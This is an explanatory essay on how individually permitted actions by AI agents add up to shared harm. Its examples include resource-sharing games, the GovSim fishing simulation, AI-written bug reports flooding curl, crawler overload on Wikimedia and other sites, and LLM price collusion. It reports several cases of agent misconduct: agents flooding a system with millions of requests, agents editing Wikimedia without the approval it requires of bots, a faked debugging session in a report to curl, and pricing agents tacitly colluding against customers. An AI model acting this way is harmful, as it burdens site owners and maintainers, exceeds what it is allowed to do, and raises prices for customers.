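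Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete over 500 rounds for a resource that could serve C of them at a time. In each round an agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If no more than C agents tried, those who tried won the round. If more than C tried, the system overloaded, and those who had held back won. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

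- Level 1: each agent tosses a coin that tells it to try with probability C/N, where N is the number of agents.
- Level 2: the agents run identical language models and learn from their results.
- Level 3: they run different models and don't learn.
- Level 4: they run different models and learn.
- Level 5: they also form groups with others that behave similarly.

Above level 1, a model continued a list of digits showing how many agents had tried in recent rounds. A program then used the model's probabilities for the next digit to calculate how likely demand was to stay within C. Each agent had a setting between 0 and 1 that determined how far it followed this forecast or did the opposite, and it learned by adjusting that setting.

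The ranking of the five levels depended on capacity per agent (C/N) and reversed near 0.5. The coins caused the fewest overloads below that ratio, while levels 4 and 5 brought overloads close to zero above it. The crossover stayed near 0.5 with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson advises running identical cheap software on seven electric cars that share two charging stations, but says the same cars would benefit from different models that learn if they had five stations.

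At level 5 the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. A group of three that moves together overloads a system with room for two, but fits into one with room for four or more. Average demand stayed at about three or four agents even when there was room for more, so some of the success at high capacity came from leaving capacity unused.

The result looks most alarming for C = 1, where at level 5 the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds while the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Seven agents that each tried for the resource at random with probability 1/7 would overload it in about 26% of rounds. Johnson describes the winners as profiting while the system fails, but under the scoring rule an agent also wins by staying away from an overloaded resource. The system worked in only 8.5% of rounds, so the agents that followed their forecasts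 rarely got the resource, and at least 75.7 of their 84.2 percentage points came from staying away.

The models were GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which are tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Johnson argues that small devices without a reliable connection will run models of this size. But the models only predicted digits and had no instructions to reason about, and separate code sorted them into groups. Setting the level 1 coin also requires knowing both C and N, and a real device may not have that information. The experiment is better evidence about simple forecasters that learn from a shared history than about modern agents.

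### Larger models in the same game

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested larger commercial models in a similar game. Agents played in groups of three or four. They were given the group size and the capacity, and were instructed to win as many rounds as possible. With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same three companies. Agents choosing by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

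The gap between larger and smaller models is weak evidence that capability makes things worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their 43 runs varied several things at once, including the agents' personalities and how randomness entered their decisions. They also give no margins of error for the comparison, and none of the models is among today's strongest.

A sentence or two in the prompt made a bigger difference than model size. When three agents using larger models shared a resource that could serve only one at a time, agents told that they were cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds, about the same as if each had asked at random with a probability of 1/3. Agents told that they were optimistic overloaded it in 89% of rounds. But caution could also mean long waits. Across all the runs, the agents that asked least often went an average of 73.5 consecutive rounds without getting the resource,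 in experiments of at most 100 rounds.

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads largely to agents reasoning alike and so acting together. This widens the swings in demand, as the variance formula for correlated agents predicts. But their data suggest a simpler cause in the groups that shared a personality. Most agents in these groups asked too often, and their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round by Mori and Johnson's measure. Three agents that each try independently in 80% of rounds would overload a single slot about 90% of the time.

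Agents with more freedom can ask for the resource far more often than once a round. In a test described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent trying to get its own job through has reason to ask more often, just as each driver has reason to take the new link.

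### GovSim and the shared lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested whether language models could manage a renewable resource. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons are left, the lake collapses permanently. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons each. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

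Most of the models tested in 2024 destroyed the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best and kept it going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Among the stronger models, overuse rose by about a fifth when the agents couldn't talk to each other. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to an established group of four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted 12 months fell to 33.3%.

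The researchers then tried a hint based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They told the agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups given the hint survived four months longer on average. But the hint also gave agents the largest sustainable amount, so the improvement may have come partly from moral reasoning and partly from not having to calculate that amount. The calculation matters because agents asked in isolation how much to take chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

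*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario and largely confirmed these findings. Without the hint, DeepSeek-V3, a newer open model, kept fish in the lake for 12 months, while GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month. With the hint, GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 months. The wording of the task also mattered. When the agents had to remove rubbish from a shared house, a task with the same mathematics, nearly all the models succeeded, including most of those that had failed at fishing.

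Groups that mixed different models were less reliable. Four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent could still last the year, but with three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents the average fell to 6.3 months, and with three GPT-4o-mini agents the lake collapsed in the first month. The GPT-4o-mini agents did reduce their catch after the others talked to them, but the first harvest came before the first conversation.

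Later work suggests that identical agents can now manage the lake, but that one bad member can still ruin it. In *Social Priors* (2026), five copies of an unmodified model lasted 12 months in all five runs. When the researchers replaced one copy with an agent trained to be antisocial, none of 15 runs lasted that long, and the average was 3.7 months. Unequal power also seems to hurt. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a shared pool of money near its maximum, while groups with more unequal power exhausted it sooner and more often.

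Even when every agent shows restraint, the resource may not support them all. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of the lake in which five agents each need seven units a round. The sustainable catch eventually falls to 28 units, which is enough for only four agents, however wisely they fish.

### Can an agent choose for all its copies?

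If the GovSim hint works, perhaps agents could keep their total use within the limit themselves. Each would consider what it would want every copy of itself to do, and then do that. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. He argued that people who reason identically will reach the same conclusion, so each should pick the conclusion that is best when everyone reaches it. It is a strong assumption that people reason identically, but two instances of the same model with the same input and no randomness will give the same answer.

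The argument weakens quickly as the agents become less alike. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. If you treat your own choice as evidence of the other's, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better only if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because your choice doesn't cause the other player's.

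Copies of an agent don't always agree on the better option, either. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them communicate, the agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time.

Designers can build the rule into the agents instead. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) tested simple learning programs, not language models, on the GovSim lake. The programs learned only from rounds in which all of them had taken the same action. Up to 200 of them kept the lake healthy for 12 months, and each caught the maximum sustainable 120 tons. Ordinary learners that treated the others as part of the environment emptied the lake in the first month. But the success depended on a random seed, agreed on before training, that made the programs all try the same actions at the same time. Without it, their actions rarely matched, and a group of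 200 also emptied the lake in the first month. A single operator can easily give all its agents the same seed, but separate operators would have to agree on one.

An agent that chooses for all its copies also has to know how many there are, because each copy's safe share shrinks as their number grows. The agent normally can't see that number, so somebody still has to count the copies and tell it.

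Some resources require the copies to do different things. If seven agents want one charging slot, they overload it if they all go and waste it if none do. The best rule they can all follow is to go with probability 1/7, which is Johnson's level 1 coin. Even then, exactly one agent turns up only about 40% of the time. A list of turns would work every time, but it requires a way to tell the agents apart.

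In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove that when identical agents choose independently, the chance that they all pick different targets is limited. For four agents and four targets, it is at most about 9%. They call this problem the symmetry trap. Asking each agent to predict the others didn't solve it, because an agent predicting its copies only repeats its own reasoning. Labels such as "leader" and "follower" didn't help on their own either. The agents did much better when they used their labels to decide who should do what, based on the situation they all faced. On the researchers' own benchmark, success rose from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%, and the total catch in GovSim rose from 207 to 400.

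Developers' published guidance to models says a little about copies of the same model, but mostly not about how they should share resources. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, tells Claude to treat other instances according to their roles. An instance that directs others counts as their operator or user, and it should treat what they send back as information, not as instructions. The discussion of honesty comes closer to the problem. Because Claude talks to so many people, it is in "an unusually repeated game", in which a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The same reasoning could apply to load on a shared server, but these passages are about authority and trust, and they don't cover how much of the server an instance should use when it can't see how many others are using it.

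Such guidance would reach only one company's models. Suppose half of the 1,000 agents on the website limit themselves to their safe share of 6 requests a minute, and the other half, from developers with no such rule, send the permitted 60. The site still receives 33,000 requests a minute, more than five times its capacity. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their programs neither detect nor punish an agent that always takes more. Their method also assumes that all the agents are in the same position, but real owners differ in what they need and how urgently.

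Owners also decide what their agents do. Even if every agent ran on the same model and would hold back by default, each owner could gain by telling its agent to take more, as each of Hardin's herders gains by adding an animal. The agents that still held back would leave more for the rest, and their owners would have a reason to tell them to take more too.

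## What has sheer volume done to the people and sites that receive it?

The resource that senders share can also be a person's working time. A volunteer who checks bug reports can read only so many a week, and each sender has the same reason to send one more as Hardin's herders had to add an animal. In real cases, recipients seldom know how many agents they are dealing with. Judging such a case requires knowing what someone actually counted, whether the individual messages or requests broke a rule, and how much of the increase came from AI.

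### Security reports to the curl project

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimates that there are up to 30 billion copies in use. A security flaw in curl could affect all of them, so the project invites anyone to report one. Until early 2026 it also paid a reward, known as a bug bounty. According to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), the bounty was $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one.

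Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, counted three or four reports a week. Seven maintainers handled them, and assessing one took anywhere from hours to several days.

By then many senders were using AI to write reports, and much of their work was worthless. One report from May 2025 described an attack through a function that does not exist in curl, and included a faked debugging session as proof. Stenberg told a conference in early 2026 that about one report in six used to describe a real flaw, but that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. At three or four reports a week, the team would have to read for six to nine weeks to find a real flaw.

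Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

At first fewer reports came in, as Stenberg wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, on February 12, 2026. Volume and quality then both rose. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the rate at about twice that of 2025. The team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, though he called his poll unscientific. Better models and the removal of the reward came within weeks of each other, so both may have helped stop the bad reports.

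A filter or penalty can reduce the time a team wastes dismissing bad reports, but any fair filter has to let good reports through, and those create more work. For each confirmed flaw, the maintainers write a patch, find out when the bug arose, and publish an advisory with an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to *The pressure* (2026), reports were arriving in late May at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team had twelve confirmed flaws to handle, a project record, with half the release cycle still to go, and Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them.

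The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, a pause that *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced two weeks ahead. Unlike the other measures, this one limited the total directly. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes rested maintainers, no emergencies and no complaints from paying customers, although Stenberg couldn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything. Most projects would struggle to keep such a limit for long, because the flaws remain while nobody is reading the reports.

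The reports resumed after the pause. According to *Daniel's week* of September 18, 2026, curl had published 45 CVE entries that year and had at least 20 more to come. The forecast in May had been 55 for the whole year. In October the team received about ten new reports a day for several days. Stenberg considered dismissing all the minor ones. But as he explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), the CVE system has an appeals process, so someone else could register a flaw that curl had rejected. Instead, from October 26, the project asked people to report anything below high severity in public, where volunteers could help.

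The project also limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed code changes) at a time, according to *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026. Anyone at the limit must finish one change before sending another, but the rule doesn't limit the total. By *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026, the project had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record. That many contributors could have 400 pull requests open without breaking the rule.

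The pressure eased somewhat late in the year but did not end. Only eight reports arrived in the week to November 21, and none described a real vulnerability. *Daniel's week* said on December 5 that the project was still getting many reports and had put off a batch of 25 until after its next release. The project planned to publish 19 CVE entries with that release, which would bring the 2026 total to about 88.

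The project had asked for these reports, so hardly any of them broke a rule. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI to some extent. He judges this mainly by their language, length and detail, so his figure doesn't measure how many of the flaws people would have found without AI. He also counted reports, not senders, and a few organisations sent a good part of them. One security company, Aisle, found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year, and one email from Anthropic in November contained 45 findings. The reports therefore came partly from fleets of agents with known operators, whom the project could ask to slow down.

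### Effort as a hidden limit

Before AI, finding a flaw in curl and writing it up took a lot of time. That limited the number of reports, even without a rule. It also discouraged weak reports, because few people would spend days on one they expected the team to reject.

Suppose a report takes 20 hours to prepare, the sender values an hour at $25, and the reward is $500. The sender then breaks even only if the maintainers are certain to accept the report. If an AI tool does the same work for $1, a 1 in 500 chance of acceptance is enough, but the maintainers still need hours or days to check the report.

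Effort can limit the number of reports and filter out poor ones, but the filter can return without the limit, as it did at curl. In 2025, reports took so little effort to produce that curl lost both. In 2026, better tools largely restored the filter, because a typical report was now accurate, but they made reports even easier to send. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes the reports as easy to generate and hard to process, and notes that the better ones take longer to assess.

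A fee could restore some of the lost deterrent. One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each one that turned out to be real. Senders would then come out ahead only if more than half of their reports were real. Careless senders would probably stop, but a company whose tools are usually right would gain by sending more. Stenberg objects to limits because anything that makes reporting harder also discourages people with good reports.

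### How delay grows as a reviewer runs out of time

A moderate rise in volume can cause a very large rise in delay. Suppose one reviewer can handle ten reports a week on average, and each sender sends only one report a year, which hardly any limit on individual senders would forbid. In the simplest model of a queue, reports arrive at random times, the time each one needs varies randomly (with an exponential distribution), and the reviewer takes them in order. If λ reports arrive in an average week and the reviewer can handle μ, the average time from arrival to decision, in weeks, is

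W = 1/(μ − λ).

The average number of reports in the queue, including the one under review, is λW.

| Senders, at one report a year each | Reports a week | Average time to a decision | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 5 | 1.4 days | 1 |
| 416 | 8 | 3.5 days | 4 |
| 468 | 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 494 | 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 510 | 9.8 | 5.2 weeks | 51 |
| 520 or more | 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

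When the number of senders rises from 260 to 494, the volume less than doubles but the delay grows tenfold, because the reviewer can't save the free hours of a quiet week for a busy one. After a busy week, the backlog shrinks only as fast as spare capacity allows, which is half a report a week when 9.5 arrive. With 624 senders, 12 reports arrive each week, and the backlog grows by about 100 a year.

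When reports are correlated, decisions take longer even at the same average volume. If the eight reports a week in the second row arrived in batches of five, perhaps because several people ran the same tool on a new release, the average time to a decision would rise from half a week to a week and a half. curl's maintainers do get duplicate reports because more than one person runs the same tools.

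Unlike those in the model, real reviewers can work faster, read less carefully or work at night, so some of the overload becomes overtime or mistakes instead of delay. In *The pressure*, Stenberg writes that his already long hours have grown longer and that his wife has voiced concern about them for the first time.

### Grant applications

Funding agencies also depend on experts with limited time. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, reported that some scientists were submitting large numbers of applications, in one case more than 40 in a single round. It suspected that AI had written some of them. Since September 25, 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed.

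The new cap stops investigators from sending 40 applications, as they could before, and spares reviewers the most extreme cases. But NIH said that relatively few investigators sent more than six a year, so the cap directly affects only a small part of the volume. If investigators who used to send one application a year sent two with some help from AI, reviewers would have twice as much to read from them, and none of those investigators would be near the limit.

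An earlier experiment reduced the number of proposals without a cap. The US National Science Foundation removed the fixed deadlines from four grant programmes in the earth sciences, so researchers could apply at any time. The programmes received 804 proposals in 2014 and 327 in the eleven months from April 2015 to March 2016, a drop of 59%. Apparently many researchers had been writing proposals because a deadline was approaching, and without one they finished only those they cared about most.

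AI had no part in that experiment and might weaken the effect. Removing a deadline works because people put off a long and tedious job. If an agent can draft a proposal in an hour, there is much less to put off.

### Crawlers and agents on websites

Websites face a similar imbalance. A crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, can request a page at almost no cost, while the site's owner pays for the servers and bandwidth. Owners can publish a file called robots.txt listing pages that crawlers should not visit, but crawlers can ignore it.

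The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, said in the site's community newspaper, The Signpost (2025), that the bandwidth used for images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed the growth largely to programs collecting images for AI models. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the requests that used the most computing resources.

The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres around the world, and slides from the Wikimedia Foundation explain that these copies are often enough to meet requests from people. A crawler that works through a whole site also requests pages that hardly anyone reads, which the main data centres have to supply. The two percentages imply that a bot's page view was at least three times as likely as a person's to be resource-intensive. A limit that counted every page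 view equally would therefore understate the load from crawlers.

Anyone may read Wikimedia's pages and reuse their content, so permitted acts caused much of this load. Crawlers were also allowed to download the public files on Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation. In May 2024 one AI crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of those files, almost 10 of them in a single day, at a cost of more than $5,000. A fault had made the crawler fetch the same files repeatedly. When Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, daily traffic for the files fell by about 75%, a more direct estimate of AI's share of the load than most sites can make.

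Drew DeVault, the founder of the code host SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that other AI crawlers were ignoring robots.txt and causing dozens of short outages a week. They requested some of the pages that are hardest for a server to produce, such as the full history of a file. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, and each address sent no more than one request in any period that SourceHut tried to measure, so even a strict limit on each address would not have stopped them.

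Libraries, museums and archives report similar trouble. In a 2025 survey by the GLAM-E Lab, which helps such institutions put their collections online, 39 of 43 respondents had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of the 39 blamed bots gathering data to train AI. Institutions with a problem were probably more likely to answer, and the attribution to bots rests on respondents' beliefs rather than measurements. The pressure has continued, and Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA*, describes it as a threat to the balance that web archives, open software collections and scientific repositories depend on.

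Bots can account for almost all of a small site's traffic. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes a database of charity donors with 1.5 million pages, whose owner counted 214 page loads by bots for each one by a person during a week in August. Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day, or about 81 a minute, and had never sent the site a visitor. Many servers could handle that rate from one crawler, but on another day bots that the owner traced to China sent 3.6 million requests, or 2,500 a minute.

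Agent traffic is hard to separate from crawler traffic, but one investigation did so. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation found that agents run by OpenAI had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). These may have contributed to a partial outage in May of the query service for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. During that outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

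Some of the agents clearly broke rules. They tried to edit pages without the disclosure and approval that Wikimedia requires of bots, and to use its tools to fetch data from other sites. But a single data query is a normal use of the query service. Wikimedia says only that the traffic may have contributed to the outage, so the case doesn't establish that agents caused it. Wikimedia's staff had to investigate before they could say whose agents these were, and the foundation has asked AI companies to make their systems easy for site owners to identify.

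Figures for the web as a whole deserve more caution, since many come from companies that sell ways of detecting or blocking bots. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) takes that share from 51Degrees, which sells software for identifying visitors' devices. 51Degrees also found that visits from bots gathering data for AI had risen by more than 60% in a year. *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers* (Montti, 2026) mentions a 300% surge, but in automated traffic of all kinds. A figure from a company with an interest in the problem can also be too low for a given site. Cloudflare, which sells protection from bots, says that Anthropic's crawlers fetch about 3,000 pages for each visitor they send to a site, but PatronView's owner measured 35,000.

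The same volume can be harmless if someone else pays for it. curl's website serves 75 terabytes a month, mostly to bots, and Stenberg said at a conference that this doesn't harm the project because a sponsor delivers the traffic for free. A volunteer project without a sponsor would have to pay for the traffic or turn visitors away.

### When more submissions are better

Many of the extra reports to curl were useful. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg writes that Aisle has found more of curl's published vulnerabilities than any other group or person, and that the project's experience with the company has been entirely positive. Aisle's staff check what their AI tools find, and have written dozens of changes to curl themselves. As of May, curl had published no high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. Anthropic later found one, Stenberg writes in *Daniel's week* of November 14,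 2026. A strict cap on reports might have kept curl from receiving that report.

AI can also reduce the work of reviewing. Many reports now include a working demonstration of the flaw, which lets a maintainer confirm it much faster. This demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce. The curl team uses AI tools to review proposed changes, though a person still approves each one. Stenberg says such tools have found more than 100 bugs that every other method had missed.

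They have been less useful for deciding which reports matter. In November, Anthropic sent curl a batch of 45 findings, which the project had signed up to receive. Anthropic's analysis had labelled all 45 as vulnerabilities and put 23 ordinary bugs in a separate list. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were real bugs but belonged in the list of ordinary ones, three weren't bugs at all, and following the advice in the last one would have created the flaw it warned about. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the gap.

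Most of the 36 bugs were unlikely ever to affect a user, and 11 of the reported bugs were still unfixed two weeks after the batch arrived. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if later batches were as trivial. Curl could withdraw because the findings came from one known operator, through a programme it had chosen to join. It would not have had that option if 45 strangers had each sent one finding.

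The extra volume has also brought extra help. Since the minor reports became public, more volunteers have been picking them up and sending fixes, many with some help from AI. Five of 2026's newcomers had each contributed at least ten accepted changes by late November. In the queue example, a second reviewer as fast as the first would double capacity to 20 reports a week and, with 494 senders, cut the average wait for a decision from two weeks to about 22 hours. But the newcomers' code needs review too, and Stenberg now spends more of his own time reading it.

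## What do individually permitted trades and prices do to a market?

Participants in a market influence one another through prices. When one investor sells shares, the price falls slightly, and other investors may sell because it fell. Each of these sales may be within the rules. Financial regulators faced this problem long before language models could trade, because rules that kept individual banks safe did not always keep the banking system safe.

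### Sound banks in an unsound system

Bank supervisors traditionally tried to stop individual banks from failing. Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, called this the micro-prudential approach. Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, wanted supervisors to give more weight to a macro-prudential approach. This approach aims to limit the cost to the economy when large parts of the financial system get into trouble together. A macro-prudential regulator looks at banks the way an investor looks at a portfolio of securities, with concern for the whole.

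Crockett argued that a step that is prudent for one bank can hurt all of them if they all take it. A bank naturally tightens its lending in a recession, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and more borrowers default. Selling assets as their prices fall has a similar effect. Contrary to a common maxim, then, the financial system may not be stable even if every institution in it is sound. Crockett also thought that trying to keep every bank sound may be excessive, because an occasional bank failure isn't the problem, and preventing every one weakens market discipline.

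A cap on leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its equity, can force banks to sell in this way. Suppose a bank has 100 of assets and 90 of debt, which leaves 10 of equity, the owners' stake. The rule allows assets of up to 10 times equity, so the bank is at its limit. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the bank has 99 of assets and only 9 of equity, a ratio of 11. To comply again, it has to bring its assets down to 90, so a loss of 1 forces it to sell 9 of assets and repay debt with the money.

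If only one bank sells 9, the price may hardly move. But suppose many banks own the same assets, and their combined sales push the price down by another 0.5%. Each bank then has 89.55 of assets and 8.55 of equity, and must sell about 4 more. If later sales move the price in the same proportion, each fall is half as large as the one before, and the total fall comes to about 2%. In a market with fewer buyers, the first sales might push the price down by a full 1%. Each bank would then have to sell the same share of its assets again, and the selling would not stop on its own.

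More generally, with a leverage cap of L, a price fall of f forces a bank at its limit to sell about (L − 1)f of its assets. If the price falls by κs when every bank sells a share s of its assets, each price fall is κ(L − 1) times the previous one. The selling fades only if κ(L − 1) is below 1, so for L = 10, κ must be below 1/9. A supervisor can read L from one bank's accounts, but not κ, which depends on how many other banks own the same assets and how many buyers are left.

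The website's limit of 60 requests a minute failed to prevent an overload, but a leverage cap can itself cause harm, because the banks sell assets to obey it.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects their findings. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length. That account begins with a mutual fund company that set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index.

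Traders were already nervous. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from $6.0 billion to $2.7 billion, according to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the US securities industry.

At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program that sold the contracts automatically. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it finished. This limit is sensible for one seller because it keeps the seller's orders small compared with everyone else's. But trading volume doesn't show how many contracts other people want to keep.

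High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Each resale added to the trading volume and so raised the number of contracts the program could sell in the next minute.

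In a simplified calculation, other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves. If the program's buyers keep what they buy, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each contract it sells is resold five times within the minute, its sales settle at about 1,960. In both cases the program stays at its limit of 9% of total trading. With eleven resales, its sales keep rising every minute without ever breaking that limit.

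The same company had sold 75,000 contracts once before, using methods that also took price and time into account. That sale took more than five hours, while the May 6 program finished in about 20 minutes.

By 2:45:28 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

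Some individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. Small investors placed many of the orders, including stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. By 3:08 p.m., most prices were back to normal.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported doubts about this account within the industry, and suggested that the rapid reselling might be a distraction from the real cause. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund company's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would make it an unlikely cause of the collapse. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were of this immediate kind. They also suggested that the usual link between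 E-mini prices and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, and the accounts behind them. High-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so a sudden change in their tactics doesn't explain the crash. They and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. These findings agree with the official explanation but don't independently support it, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of the study.

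In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said that these orders had also contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year. To the extent that his orders mattered, a forbidden act helped cause the crash. But none of the explanations requires the fund company's program to have exceeded 9%.

### Software that learns to keep prices high

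Customers can also lose when prices are too stable. A shop may generally charge what it likes, and competition law mainly forbids sellers from agreeing on prices. But if every seller's software calculates that undercutting the others would be unprofitable, customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with simple learning programs in a simulated market. In the main version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Economic theory predicts that each will charge about 1.47 if they compete, and that a single owner of both would charge about 1.92. At the higher price, about 73 of every 100 customers buy anything, compared with 94 at the competitive price, but profit is about 50% higher.

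Each firm set its price with a program that used Q-learning. The program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices both firms charged last time. It usually picks the price with the best estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table based on what it earns. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but the two firms still captured about 85% of the extra profit a single owner could have made. Three firms captured 64%, and four captured 56%.

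The programs kept prices high by punishing cuts. When the researchers forced one program to lower its price, the other lowered its own, so the cut brought no lasting gain. Both then gradually returned to the higher prices.

Critics doubted that this could happen in practice, because the programs took about 850,000 rounds to learn. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years. A competitor could also exploit such a program while it was still learning.

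Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) answered this objection in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by using language models, which are already trained when a firm starts using them. They put two GPT-4 agents into nearly the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote plans for its next round. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or that its competitor was also a program. They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions.

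Both versions of the instructions led to prices above the competitive level. One included a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability, and with it the two firms together earned close to what a single owner of both would have earned. The other included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales, and it led to lower prices than the first. Neither version contained signs of a cartel.

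The agents' written plans help explain the prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected the agents' behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices.

Fish and colleagues acknowledge the fair objection that their market may be unrealistic. It is simple, with two sellers in the main experiment, no new competitors and a fixed number of rounds. The result held under several changes, including random demand, firms of unequal strength and sellers that used different pricing algorithms, and it held again in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The experiment may also understate the problem, because real agents might be able to send each other messages.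 Fish and colleagues mention a test by Andon Labs in which agents used other channels to collude, though competition law already forbids explicit agreements to do so.

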